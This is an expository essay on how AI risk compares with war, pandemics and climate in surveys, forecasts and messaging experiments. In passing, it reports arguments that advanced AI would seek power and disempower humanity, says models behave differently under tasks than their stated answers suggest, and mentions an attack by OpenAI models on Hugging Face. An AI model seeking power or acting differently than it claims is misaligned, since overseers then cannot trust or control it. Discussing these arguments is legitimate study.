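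The survey by Saeri and colleagues ranks dangers, but it does not show where money would do the most good, because it did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. If the same budget could cut either environmental harm from 12% to 11.5% or competitive dynamics from 7% to 5%, spending it on the lower-ranked risk would prevent more catastrophes, and would do more good if the catastrophes were equally bad. On this scale they might not be, because one could cost $100 billion and the other could be a war.

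## AI among other global risks

The experts in the MIT survey compared AI risks only with one another, but governments also have to prepare for wars, pandemics and a warming climate. Comparing AI with those dangers could change the estimate of how likely or harmful an AI catastrophe is, AI's rank among the dangers, and the remedy a government chooses. These can change separately. For example, halving every estimate would not change the ranking, and a government may be able to do little about the highest-ranked danger.

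### How general risk assessments treat AI

The World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, publishes an annual ranking of global risks. Its *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks 33 risks by how severe survey respondents expect them to be over the next two and ten years. The Forum says more than 1,300 people took part in the survey. AI has its own entry, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies".

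| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation (trade wars, sanctions) | 1 | 19 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Extreme weather | 4 | 1 |
| Cyber insecurity | 6 | 8 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 24 | 3 |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 26 | 2 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30 | 5 |

AI climbs 25 places between the two lists, more than any other risk. Biodiversity loss climbs 24 places, but its severity score worsens the most. The ranks don't show how far apart the risks are or separate likelihood from impact.

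The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for AI's 30th place in its ranking of risks over the next two years. Respondents may consider AI a minor problem for now because they think the danger is still distant, or they may count it as part of other risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. If the second explanation is right, AI's rank understates their concern, because they have already put much of its danger near the top of the list under other names.

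A risk's rank also depends on the survey method. When the World Economic Forum asked people to pick the single most worrying risk for 2026, AI came eighth, with 4% of the answers, or only about 50 people. A small, very worried group can lift a risk into the top ten on a question like this, but it has less effect when everyone scores every risk.

Half of the top ten risks in the World Economic Forum's ten-year ranking are environmental, partly because the Forum splits the environment into six risks and gives AI only one entry. The MIT AI Risk Repository divides AI risk into 24 categories, only one of which covers environmental harm. Counting entries would therefore make the environment look dominant in the first list and marginal in the second.

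In the World Economic Forum's ten-year risk ranking, AI places above infectious diseases and weapons of mass destruction, neither of which makes the top ten. Respondents don't necessarily expect AI to kill more people, because the Forum discusses its effects on labour markets, societies and global security, and someone who mainly feared unemployment could have scored it highly. The Forum also attributes the high ten-year ranks of environmental risks to their "existential nature", using "existential" more loosely than Bostrom or Ord do.

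The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 medium- and long-term risks in seven themes, including technology, the environment and biosecurity. The government still assesses sudden, or acute, risks mainly in its National Risk Register, where it plots them on a grid of likelihood against impact. According to MLex's *UK data, AI, finance sectors face heightened ‘chronic risks’* (2025), the chronic risks include the concentration of technology and AI-enabled cybercrime, in which AI amplifies an older problem.

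A likelihood score works for a flood, which either happens in a given period or doesn't, but less well for cybercrime, which is already happening. Officials mostly need to know how much worse cybercrime will get. Separating acute from chronic risks also splits AI between two documents. A sudden AI-assisted attack on the power grid would belong in the register, while the slow loss of resilience that Kasirzadeh describes would belong in the chronic analysis. Neither document would show how that loss makes society more vulnerable to such an attack.

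RAND, an American research institute, summarised its 2024 Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment in a chart that Grey and Segerie reproduce. The chart shows threats as ovals whose position and size express qualitative judgements rather than precise numbers. The evidence may not support anything more precise, but an official can't tell from the chart whether one risk is twice or a hundred times as large as another.

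The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) describes AI mainly as an amplifier that "changes the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist". In it, Angela Kellett summarises an 18-month project with the Future of Life Institute. The project held roundtables on AI's role in nuclear weapons, biosecurity, cyberattacks and the military, but not on climate change. Kellett doesn't score or rank the risks. The project looked instead for lessons from governing other technologies and for policies that would work in a range of possible futures.

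A ranking of global risks can change depending on whether AI is treated as a hazard or as an amplifier of other hazards, even if everyone's view of each danger stays the same. Suppose that over some decade the chance of nuclear war is 2%, of an engineered pandemic 1%, and of a catastrophe AI causes on its own 0.5%. Without AI, suppose the first two would be 1.6% and 0.5%.

| Danger | AI as a separate hazard only | AI also charged with what it adds to other dangers |
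|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Engineered pandemic | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| AI | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Sum | 3.5% | 3.5% |

AI moves from last place to second between the columns, although the total stays the same. Neither column is the right one. Abolishing nuclear weapons would remove the whole 2% chance of nuclear war, and keeping AI out of nuclear decisions would remove 0.4 percentage points of it. A government can compare these measures without deciding whether to count the overlap as a nuclear risk or an AI risk.

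### Estimates with something to compare them to

Evidence that comparison changes estimates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict future events. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Institute's 2022 tournament, which brought together experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute and Williams report that 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part. The Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates.

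In a follow-up, people from the same sample of graduates saw the odds of ten reference events, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then estimated each risk by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Group and method | Median chance of human extinction by 2100 | Median chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
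|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| Graduates, answering in percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Graduates, "1 in X" after reference events | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The graduates' estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, and their estimate for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes this to anchoring, people's tendency when unsure to guess close to a number they have just seen. The comparisons with lightning and presidents may have lowered the answers, but the percentage format may also have raised the original ones, since people rarely use percentages for anything less likely than 1%.

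The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. A cleaner test would give some people the lightning example as a percentage and others the "1 in X" format with only everyday examples, such as rolling a five on a die.

The lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years. At that rate, humanity's chance of dying out in the 78 years to 2100 would be about 1 in 13,000, even without nuclear weapons or AI. Humans are more numerous and adaptable than most mammals, so their risk may be lower, but an answer of 1 in 15 million is over 1,000 times lower than 1 in 13,000.

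Forecasting Research Institute and Williams also report that the graduates' median date for human extinction was the year 2500. If that means an even chance of extinction by then, and the risk is the same every year, the chance by 2100 is about 11%. Yet the graduates expected only 9 billion more births, which would take about 70 years at the current rate. Most of them probably had no settled estimate before they were asked.

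People usually treat very small probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight once someone asks about them, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023). The Institute was testing comparisons as a remedy, by asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of AI researchers, suggests that expertise and training with numbers might reduce the effect of examples on risk estimates. It found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, so further examples seem unlikely to lower their estimates drastically. But people who already worry about AI may also think about it more, and only repeating the experiment with researchers would settle the question.

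Some risk assessors already include reference events in their methods. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) divides likelihood into levels that each span a factor of ten, with examples from dice, cards and sport. The examples need checking, because rolling a double six three times in a row is listed under 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, while the true odds are 1 in 46,656. An assessor who relied on that example could place an equally unlikely AI accident at much too high a level.

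### How the wording changes the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) shows that smaller changes in wording also affect specialists' answers. Its October 2023 survey received responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Those asked about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" saw one of three versions of the question.

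| What would cause the catastrophe | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from all of them combined. Yet respondents' median estimate for loss of control was twice their median for AI advances overall. The medians exaggerate the difference because people tend to answer in round numbers, but the means also differ by more than chance would readily explain. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians, though far fewer people answered it.

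The researchers were not necessarily illogical. Some may have read the second version as asking how likely extinction would be if people could not control advanced AI, which is a different question whose answer should be higher. Nobody answered both versions, so no individual contradicted themselves.

In another question, respondents assumed that AI as capable as people would one day exist, and divided 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, lower than for any of the three direct questions. It should have been higher, because the category is at least as broad as extinction and respondents were assuming that such AI would exist. Having to assign some probability to good outcomes seems to have lowered it.

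The choice of respondents can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the first version for the audience of an event at Harvard University, whose median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk. The question also differed slightly, people chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years. The gap between 5% and 50% therefore doesn't show how much any one of these differences mattered.

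### The unpacking effect

In the unpacking effect, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described in 1994, people judge a category more likely when someone lists its parts. The list reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked, and each part is easier to picture than the whole category.

For example, one group might put the chance of "a catastrophe involving AI" at 10%. Another group, shown the same event divided into parts, might give 4% to an AI-assisted pandemic, 3% to a cyberattack on power grids, 3% to loss of control and 6% to anything else. Its total is 16%, even though the two groups have the same information.

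People can judge a danger to be greater when its parts are listed separately than when they are asked about it as a whole. The higher total isn't always a mistake, because people asked about the whole may have forgotten a part, such as power grids. But it makes comparisons unfair when only one of the dangers is broken down. Climate change would probably look worse if a survey listed crop failures, heatwaves, floods and wars over water. The separate ratings of 24 AI risks that Saeri and colleagues collected therefore can't show how AI would compare with nuclear war if people were asked only one broad question about nuclear war.

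The unpacking effect might also help explain the AI researchers' answers. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" describes a particular scenario, while "future AI advances" leaves people to think of one. This is only a possible explanation, since the survey named one scenario rather than listing them all.

Splitting an event into steps that must all happen tends to lower its estimated probability. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages (0.5^6 ≈ 1.6%). As titotal points out, Silver treated the stages as too independent, because a candidate who survives the early ones is more likely to survive the rest. An argument about AI that multiplies six doubtful steps can go wrong in the same way. A sceptic who lists the steps a catastrophe requires and a worried expert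 who lists the routes to one may therefore reach very different figures, partly because they divided the problem differently.

### When AI changes places with other dangers

Estimates of risks can change greatly without changing how the risks rank. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 40% of their median for extinction from any cause. After the lightning examples, the share was 50%, even though the examples had lowered the estimates by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

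The time horizon had the opposite effect on the superforecasters' rankings. These are their median estimates of the chance of extinction from two causes:

| By the end of | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to do so by 2100. The Forum's respondents also saw AI as a bigger problem over the longer term, although they were judging a much wider range of harms. The superforecasters gave their estimates just before ChatGPT appeared, so the 2030 figures in particular are a poor guide to what they would say now.

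The ranking also depends on who makes it. The superforecasters considered nuclear war about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction by 2100, whereas Ord thought engineered pandemics about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe also includes permanent collapse and dystopia, but that hardly explains the reversed order.

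Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament spent months considering several risks together, but few changed their minds. Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease. A person's estimate for AI may therefore partly reflect how dangerous they think the world is in general. If so, the ratio between their estimates is more informative than any single estimate.

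As in the MIT survey, the threshold for a catastrophe matters too. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes one proposal to count any disaster that kills at least 10 million people or costs at least $10 trillion. A pandemic that killed 20 million people would qualify but fall far short of the 800 million deaths that some other definitions require.

### Doubts about extinction and the expected-value reply

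*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the argument that advanced AI would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough to support the conclusion. Money is useful to nearly everyone, yet few people rob banks, because they also care about other things. The argument for extinction requires AI systems to want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad finds that neither the examples of AI training gone wrong nor the mathematical theorems on power-seeking establish that they would.

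Thorstad asked a chatbot whether it would infect people with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a model's answer about an imaginary scenario is poor evidence of what it will do when pursuing a task, as the laboratory tests in the International AI Safety Report showed.

Many longtermists, who consider improving the far future a key moral priority, name AI as the greatest existential risk of this century. Thorstad concludes that if the case for that risk is weak, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive causes. But a longtermist who accepted Thorstad's objections might move money to engineered pandemics instead, since Ord ranked them second. Present-day causes would gain most if the other threats to the far future also looked small, or if the doubts extended to longtermism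 itself. Thorstad's objections also do not address deliberate misuse of AI.

A common argument is that even a small chance of extinction matters because so many people would die. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* makes this argument about the risk that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. With 6 billion people alive, a probability of 1 in 6 billion amounts to one expected death. One safety study's upper limit on the risk, about 1 in 50 million over ten years, amounts to 120 expected deaths. Most people would call that chance negligible, even though few would approve an experiment that was sure to kill 120 people.

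The same calculation shows how much depends on the estimate for AI. The table uses today's population of about 8 billion. Its last column uses the 500 billion future people the superforecasters expected, to give a rough upper limit on the future lives at stake.

| Chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 | Expected deaths among people alive | Expected loss of future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 million (graduates, "1 in X") | About 270 | About 17,000 |
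| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 30 million | 1.9 billion |
| 3% (experts) | 240 million | 15 billion |

Extinction from AI is an enormous problem if the superforecasters' estimate is right, even for someone who cares only about people alive today. But if the graduates' lower estimate is right, it is a much smaller problem than many ordinary diseases, and even counting future generations doesn't make it a large one. The expected value argument therefore doesn't make every small probability of extinction a large problem.

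A defender can answer that uncertainty should raise the estimate. Someone who was 90% sure of the 1-in-30-million figure but gave the experts' 3% a 10% chance of being right would put the overall risk at about 0.3%, almost all of it from the experts' figure. Grey and Segerie add that an existential catastrophe leaves nobody to learn from the mistake, which leads some researchers to favour preventing unlikely extremes alongside work on current harms.

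Critics doubt that anyone can assign that one-in-ten chance. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that past accidents and technological revolutions are too unlike the creation of superintelligent AI to yield a probability, though they can offer qualitative lessons. Even plentiful data may not help much in estimating the chance of extreme events. titotal extends the trend from 13,000 terrorist attacks to the whole human population and gets a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction within 50 years, but advises readers not to take the result very seriously.

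The choice of remedy also depends on what the money would achieve. Suppose a safety programme would cut the risk of AI-caused extinction by one thirty-eighth, from 0.38% to 0.37%. That would prevent 800,000 expected deaths among people alive today. If a health charity can save a life for $5,000, the programme would be the better buy at any price below $4 billion. If the risk were instead 1 in 30 million, the same proportional cut would prevent about seven expected deaths, and the programme would be the better buy only below about $35,000.

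The case for some measures depends much less on the estimated risk from AI. Better disease surveillance and faster vaccine production would help against both natural pandemics and those engineered with AI, so a health ministry could justify them without settling how much danger AI adds. Research on keeping control of advanced AI has fewer uses outside AI, so the case for funding it depends much more on the disputed probabilities.

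## Experiments on whether existential warnings reduce concern about present harms

Even if the danger of extinction is real, warnings about it could do damage by making people care less about discrimination, fraud and other harms AI already causes. As Swoboda and colleagues state it, this distraction argument covers resources as well as attention, so surveys of the public can test only part of it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain rated AI's dangers, most of them after reading a few headlines. Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them think present harms were less serious.

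### What the participants read and rated

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. Another read five about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the prose would be similar across groups.

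| Experiment | Participants | Main ratings |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | AI's capability to cause each type of outcome |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood and impact |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability, likelihood and impact |

The researchers recruited all participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. No one participated more than once.

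For the capability question in February, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. They later realised that this wording might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The June experiment used all three questions.

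### How far the ratings moved

The numbers below show how far the existential headlines raised or lowered the average rating.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
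| Capability to cause present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| Capability to cause present harms | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause present harms | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

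A P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would be expected to pass by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the adjusted values set a stricter standard.

The effects were modest. A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is 7% of the scale's range. Six of the seven estimates for present harms were increases, but only the February one was clearly more than chance.

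The exception is the fall in the perceived impact of present harms in May. It was about 5% of the scale, proportionally nearly as large as the main effect on existential risk, and narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. It did not reappear in June, and chance does not easily explain the difference between the two results. Half of the May participants were British, whereas all of the June participants were American. The questionnaires also differed: each person rated one statement about each type of risk in May, but all of the statements in June. Either difference could have affected the results, so the finding for Britain is less settled than the article's title suggests.

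The June estimates and their unadjusted P values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for impact and −0.2 to +0.3 for likelihood. A large fall in either rating would have shown up, so the lack of a statistically significant result is less likely to be due to a small sample.

Even after reading about extinction, participants also thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if existential harm means the end of humanity. They gave their ratings on a ten-point scale, which can't show that one outcome would be thousands of times worse than another.

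None of the three questions measured how worried people were. Someone can think extinction unlikely and still fear it more than anything else. The title of the University of Zurich's press release for the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, therefore goes slightly beyond what the ratings show. In the release, Hoes says more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

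### What five headlines can show

Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the differences between groups to the headlines. But reading five headlines in a survey is very different from seeing the same theme in the news for months. The participants had probably already heard about both kinds of danger, and a few more headlines may do little to change beliefs that people have held for a year.

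Another difficulty is that comparing the existential group with the control group measures the effect of adding stories about extinction to what people already know. On a front page, a story about extinction may instead replace one about a biased hiring tool, so readers never learn about the tool. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms comes closest to that situation.

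No independent team appears to have published a direct replication by late 2026. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against the simple claim that existential warnings distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open how such warnings affect political agendas, funding and regulation. This is reasonable because the experiments did not study people setting budgets or drafting laws.

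### Ratings, choices and budgets

Every concern can rise at once on a rating scale. Suppose a woman rates her concern about AI discrimination and about AI-caused extinction before and after reading a frightening article. She then divides £100 between charities working on the two problems, in proportion to her ratings.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about discrimination | 8 | 9 |
| Concern about extinction | 4 | 7 |
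| Donation to work on discrimination | £67 | £56 |
| Donation to work on extinction | £33 | £44 |

The respondent is more concerned about discrimination than before, yet when she divides a fixed sum between charities, she gives £11 less to the one working on it. A rating scale would not show this distraction, because her concern has risen. Asking her which problem matters more would also miss it, because she still ranks discrimination first.

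Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rank the risks and measured whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development. They report neither result in the article's main text. They have made their data public, so other researchers could check whether the rankings changed.

Questions that limit the number of answers can produce very different results from ratings. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. When pollsters ask directly about loss of control over AI, around 60% of people say it concerns them. These results are compatible, because someone can be concerned about AI without considering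 it one of the three most likely causes of extinction.

AI researchers show a similar pattern. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of those surveyed were most worried about an existential threat, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. This is compatible with the median estimate of a 5% or greater chance of extinction in the large survey of AI researchers, because a researcher might accept that estimate and still worry most about misinformation, which is already spreading.

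These surveys record priorities at one moment. They can't test whether existential warnings distract people from present harms, because they didn't compare respondents who had first seen such a warning with respondents who hadn't.

Forced-choice survey questions create a trade-off whether or not one exists. A government can increase its total spending on AI safety, and a law requiring companies to test models before release could uncover both biased answers and dangerous knowledge of weapons. Respondents who have to pick one problem may never face that choice as voters.

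The best design would collect both choices and ratings. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does this by showing participants two proposed regulations side by side, asking them to choose one, and then asking how strongly they support or oppose each. The proposals differ in whether they aim to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation, so the study doesn't measure how people would choose between preventing extinction and preventing discrimination. Researchers could adapt the design by using those two aims instead and showing half the participants headlines about existential risk beforehand. No published experiment on AI appears to have done this, or to have asked people to divide a budget after an existential warning.

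### Whether people run out of worry

If existential warnings distracted people from present harms, psychologists' "finite pool of worry" hypothesis would explain why. Under this hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying about a new threat reduces worry about an older one. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* contrasts it with affect generalisation, in which fear of one danger makes others seem worse. The February 2024 rise in AI's perceived capability to cause present harms fits affect generalisation better.

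The Covid-19 pandemic was a much harsher test than five headlines. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants considered it a bigger threat than Covid-19.

Other research found some displacement. The review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* reports evidence that climate worry, online discussion of the climate and attention to climate news declined during the pandemic, though the evidence for a finite pool of worry is mixed overall. The findings may differ partly because studies measure different things. Someone who spends an evening reading about the pandemic has less time to read about the climate, but may still tell a pollster the next day that they are as concerned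 about it as ever. Attention may therefore be more limited than concern, and Hoes and Gilardi's ratings would not capture a loss of attention.

### Which warnings make people want to act

Campaigners have tested which messages about AI persuade people, but that is a different question from whether one message weakens concern about another. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

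Each person answered 15 questions. In each, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues chose this method, called maximum difference scaling, because people using rating scales tend to give high marks to almost everything. A theme scores above zero if people pick its messages as most compelling more often than as least compelling.

Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to the next. Existential risk scored lowest overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, and its highest rank was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

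The authors work for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, the campaign agency Blue State and the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI risks. They have an interest in finding a message that works, and before presenting the test they argue that extinction is a poor one. But they don't dismiss the danger. They say early warnings of extinction moved them to act, and they hope that public anger about jobs and children will lead to safety testing, audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that governments might stop at age limits for chatbots.

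The scores are relative, so one theme had to come last even if all 18 messages made people want to act. The test also had no control group, and participants only chose messages. It supports leading with jobs or children in a campaign that can use only one theme, but gives much less support to Trippenbach and colleagues' broader conclusion that existential risk is not an effective theme.

Concrete harms did not always score higher than catastrophic ones. Weapons of mass destruction scored moderately well, while inequality and mental health, both present-day concerns, scored poorly. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could greatly lower its average. Mental health scored poorly mostly because of a single message about a chatbot therapist, and without it the theme would have scored about zero.

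Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth and respond less to dangers they can't connect with their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but they come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues say they have no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to AI.

A campaign may be able to combine warnings about present harms and existential risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a message that begins with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face, and ends with future catastrophe. The consultancy tested messages on focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women in July and August 2026, and reports that this sequence worked with all of them. The tests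 didn't use random assignment, so they can't show that the order mattered or that the ending added anything.

### Experiments with environmental warnings

Trippenbach and colleagues' six themes did not include the environment. In the same month, Clearer Thinking also left it out of a study of 16 concerns about AI, and noted that data centres' effects on local communities became more prominent in public debate during the study.

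Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, did include it in a randomised trial with 3,467 participants. Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), an article from the lab, explains that the trial compared 11 arguments about AI's harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives some of the scores for how willing the participants, all British adults, were to act:

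| Harm | Score on the lab's index |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The index ranks the arguments but doesn't measure how many more people would act after reading one than another. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is better evidence than a stated intention, but the post doesn't break the total down by argument. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

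Jobs did much worse here than in the American test. The countries and methods differ, and Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups suggest another reason. People cared a great deal about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, so they rarely connected the threat with politics. A planned data centre has a specific location and needs a permit, so neighbours have a definite project to oppose. In a Gallup poll cited by Waging Nonviolence, 71% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. Their reasons included water, noise and air pollution, so the environmental harms that motivate people may be mostly local.

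Social Change Lab also has ties to environmental campaigning. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent donors and mentions the founder's extensive work with the protest group Extinction Rebellion. The lab registered its plans before the trial, which limits its freedom to pick a favourable result afterwards, but it still chose and wrote the arguments.

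In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested environmental messages on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Some read about AI saving energy and others about how much energy it uses, with either a scientist or a journalist as the source. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

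The control group's average rating was 8.5. The negative text lowered ratings by 29 points and the positive text raised them by 21, while the source made almost no difference. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. The negative text raised it by only about 5 points on another 200-point scale.

Although the negative text was about energy, it also lowered people's rating of AI's effect on humanity in general by about 11 points. This again looks like generalisation, where one complaint about AI makes the whole technology seem worse. But Brodeur and colleagues did not ask about extinction or discrimination, so it is unclear which other worries grew.

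Environmental information can also change what people do when an alternative is easily available. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) let 365 participants choose between a large language model and a smaller, more efficient one. Showing them the models' energy use multiplied the odds of choosing the smaller one by more than 12. If 20% would have chosen it anyway, that would raise the share to about 75%. Those who picked the smaller model were less satisfied with it and thought its quality was lower, which the researchers describe as a placebo effect. Participants faced a real trade-off between energy use and performance, but they were not asked to weigh two dangers against each other.

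None of these experiments tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about data centres, or whether anger about data centres makes them care less about people whom an algorithm has treated unfairly. Hoes and Gilardi's design could test both if it added one more set of headlines and asked participants to divide a sum of money.

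## The warnings of autumn 2026 and the record on attention, law and money

Two waves of warnings that AI might wipe out humanity, in spring 2023 and autumn 2026, provide some evidence of what legislators, regulators and donors do after hearing such warnings, because laws, votes and grants leave a public record. Survey experiments can't show what these groups go on to do.

### The reply to the 2023 extinction statement

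In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Critics soon said the statement was a distraction. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction*, the linguist Emily Bender called it a "media stunt" that made the companies' technology look more powerful than it was and drew attention away from harms such as biased output. The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni thought the statement steered the public towards a story that suited the companies' business model. In *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, Hanna and Bender later called for policy that was based on solid research and kept the focus on not using AI to hurt people.

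*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), by Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, was a more conciliatory reply. It disputed the priority given to extinction without assuming that work on extinction must compete with work on existing risks. It proposed institutions that would reduce existing risks and prepare society for new ones.

### The argument, premise by premise

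The distraction argument, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, holds that talk of existential risk has four effects and that these effects distract people from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

| Claimed effect | Swoboda and colleagues' answer |
|---|---|
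| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Executives are prominent, but probably because they were already rich and powerful |
| Companies steer public debate towards the future | There is little evidence of this, and companies also respond to present harms, as when Google withdrew an image generator over biased and inaccurate pictures |
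| Politicians concentrate on future systems | California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk |

They also doubt the second premise, because attention and money are not always a fixed sum and some rules help with both kinds of danger. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend its time cleaning the training data, which may do little to prevent a future loss of control. Overall, they judge the argument "largely unsupported".

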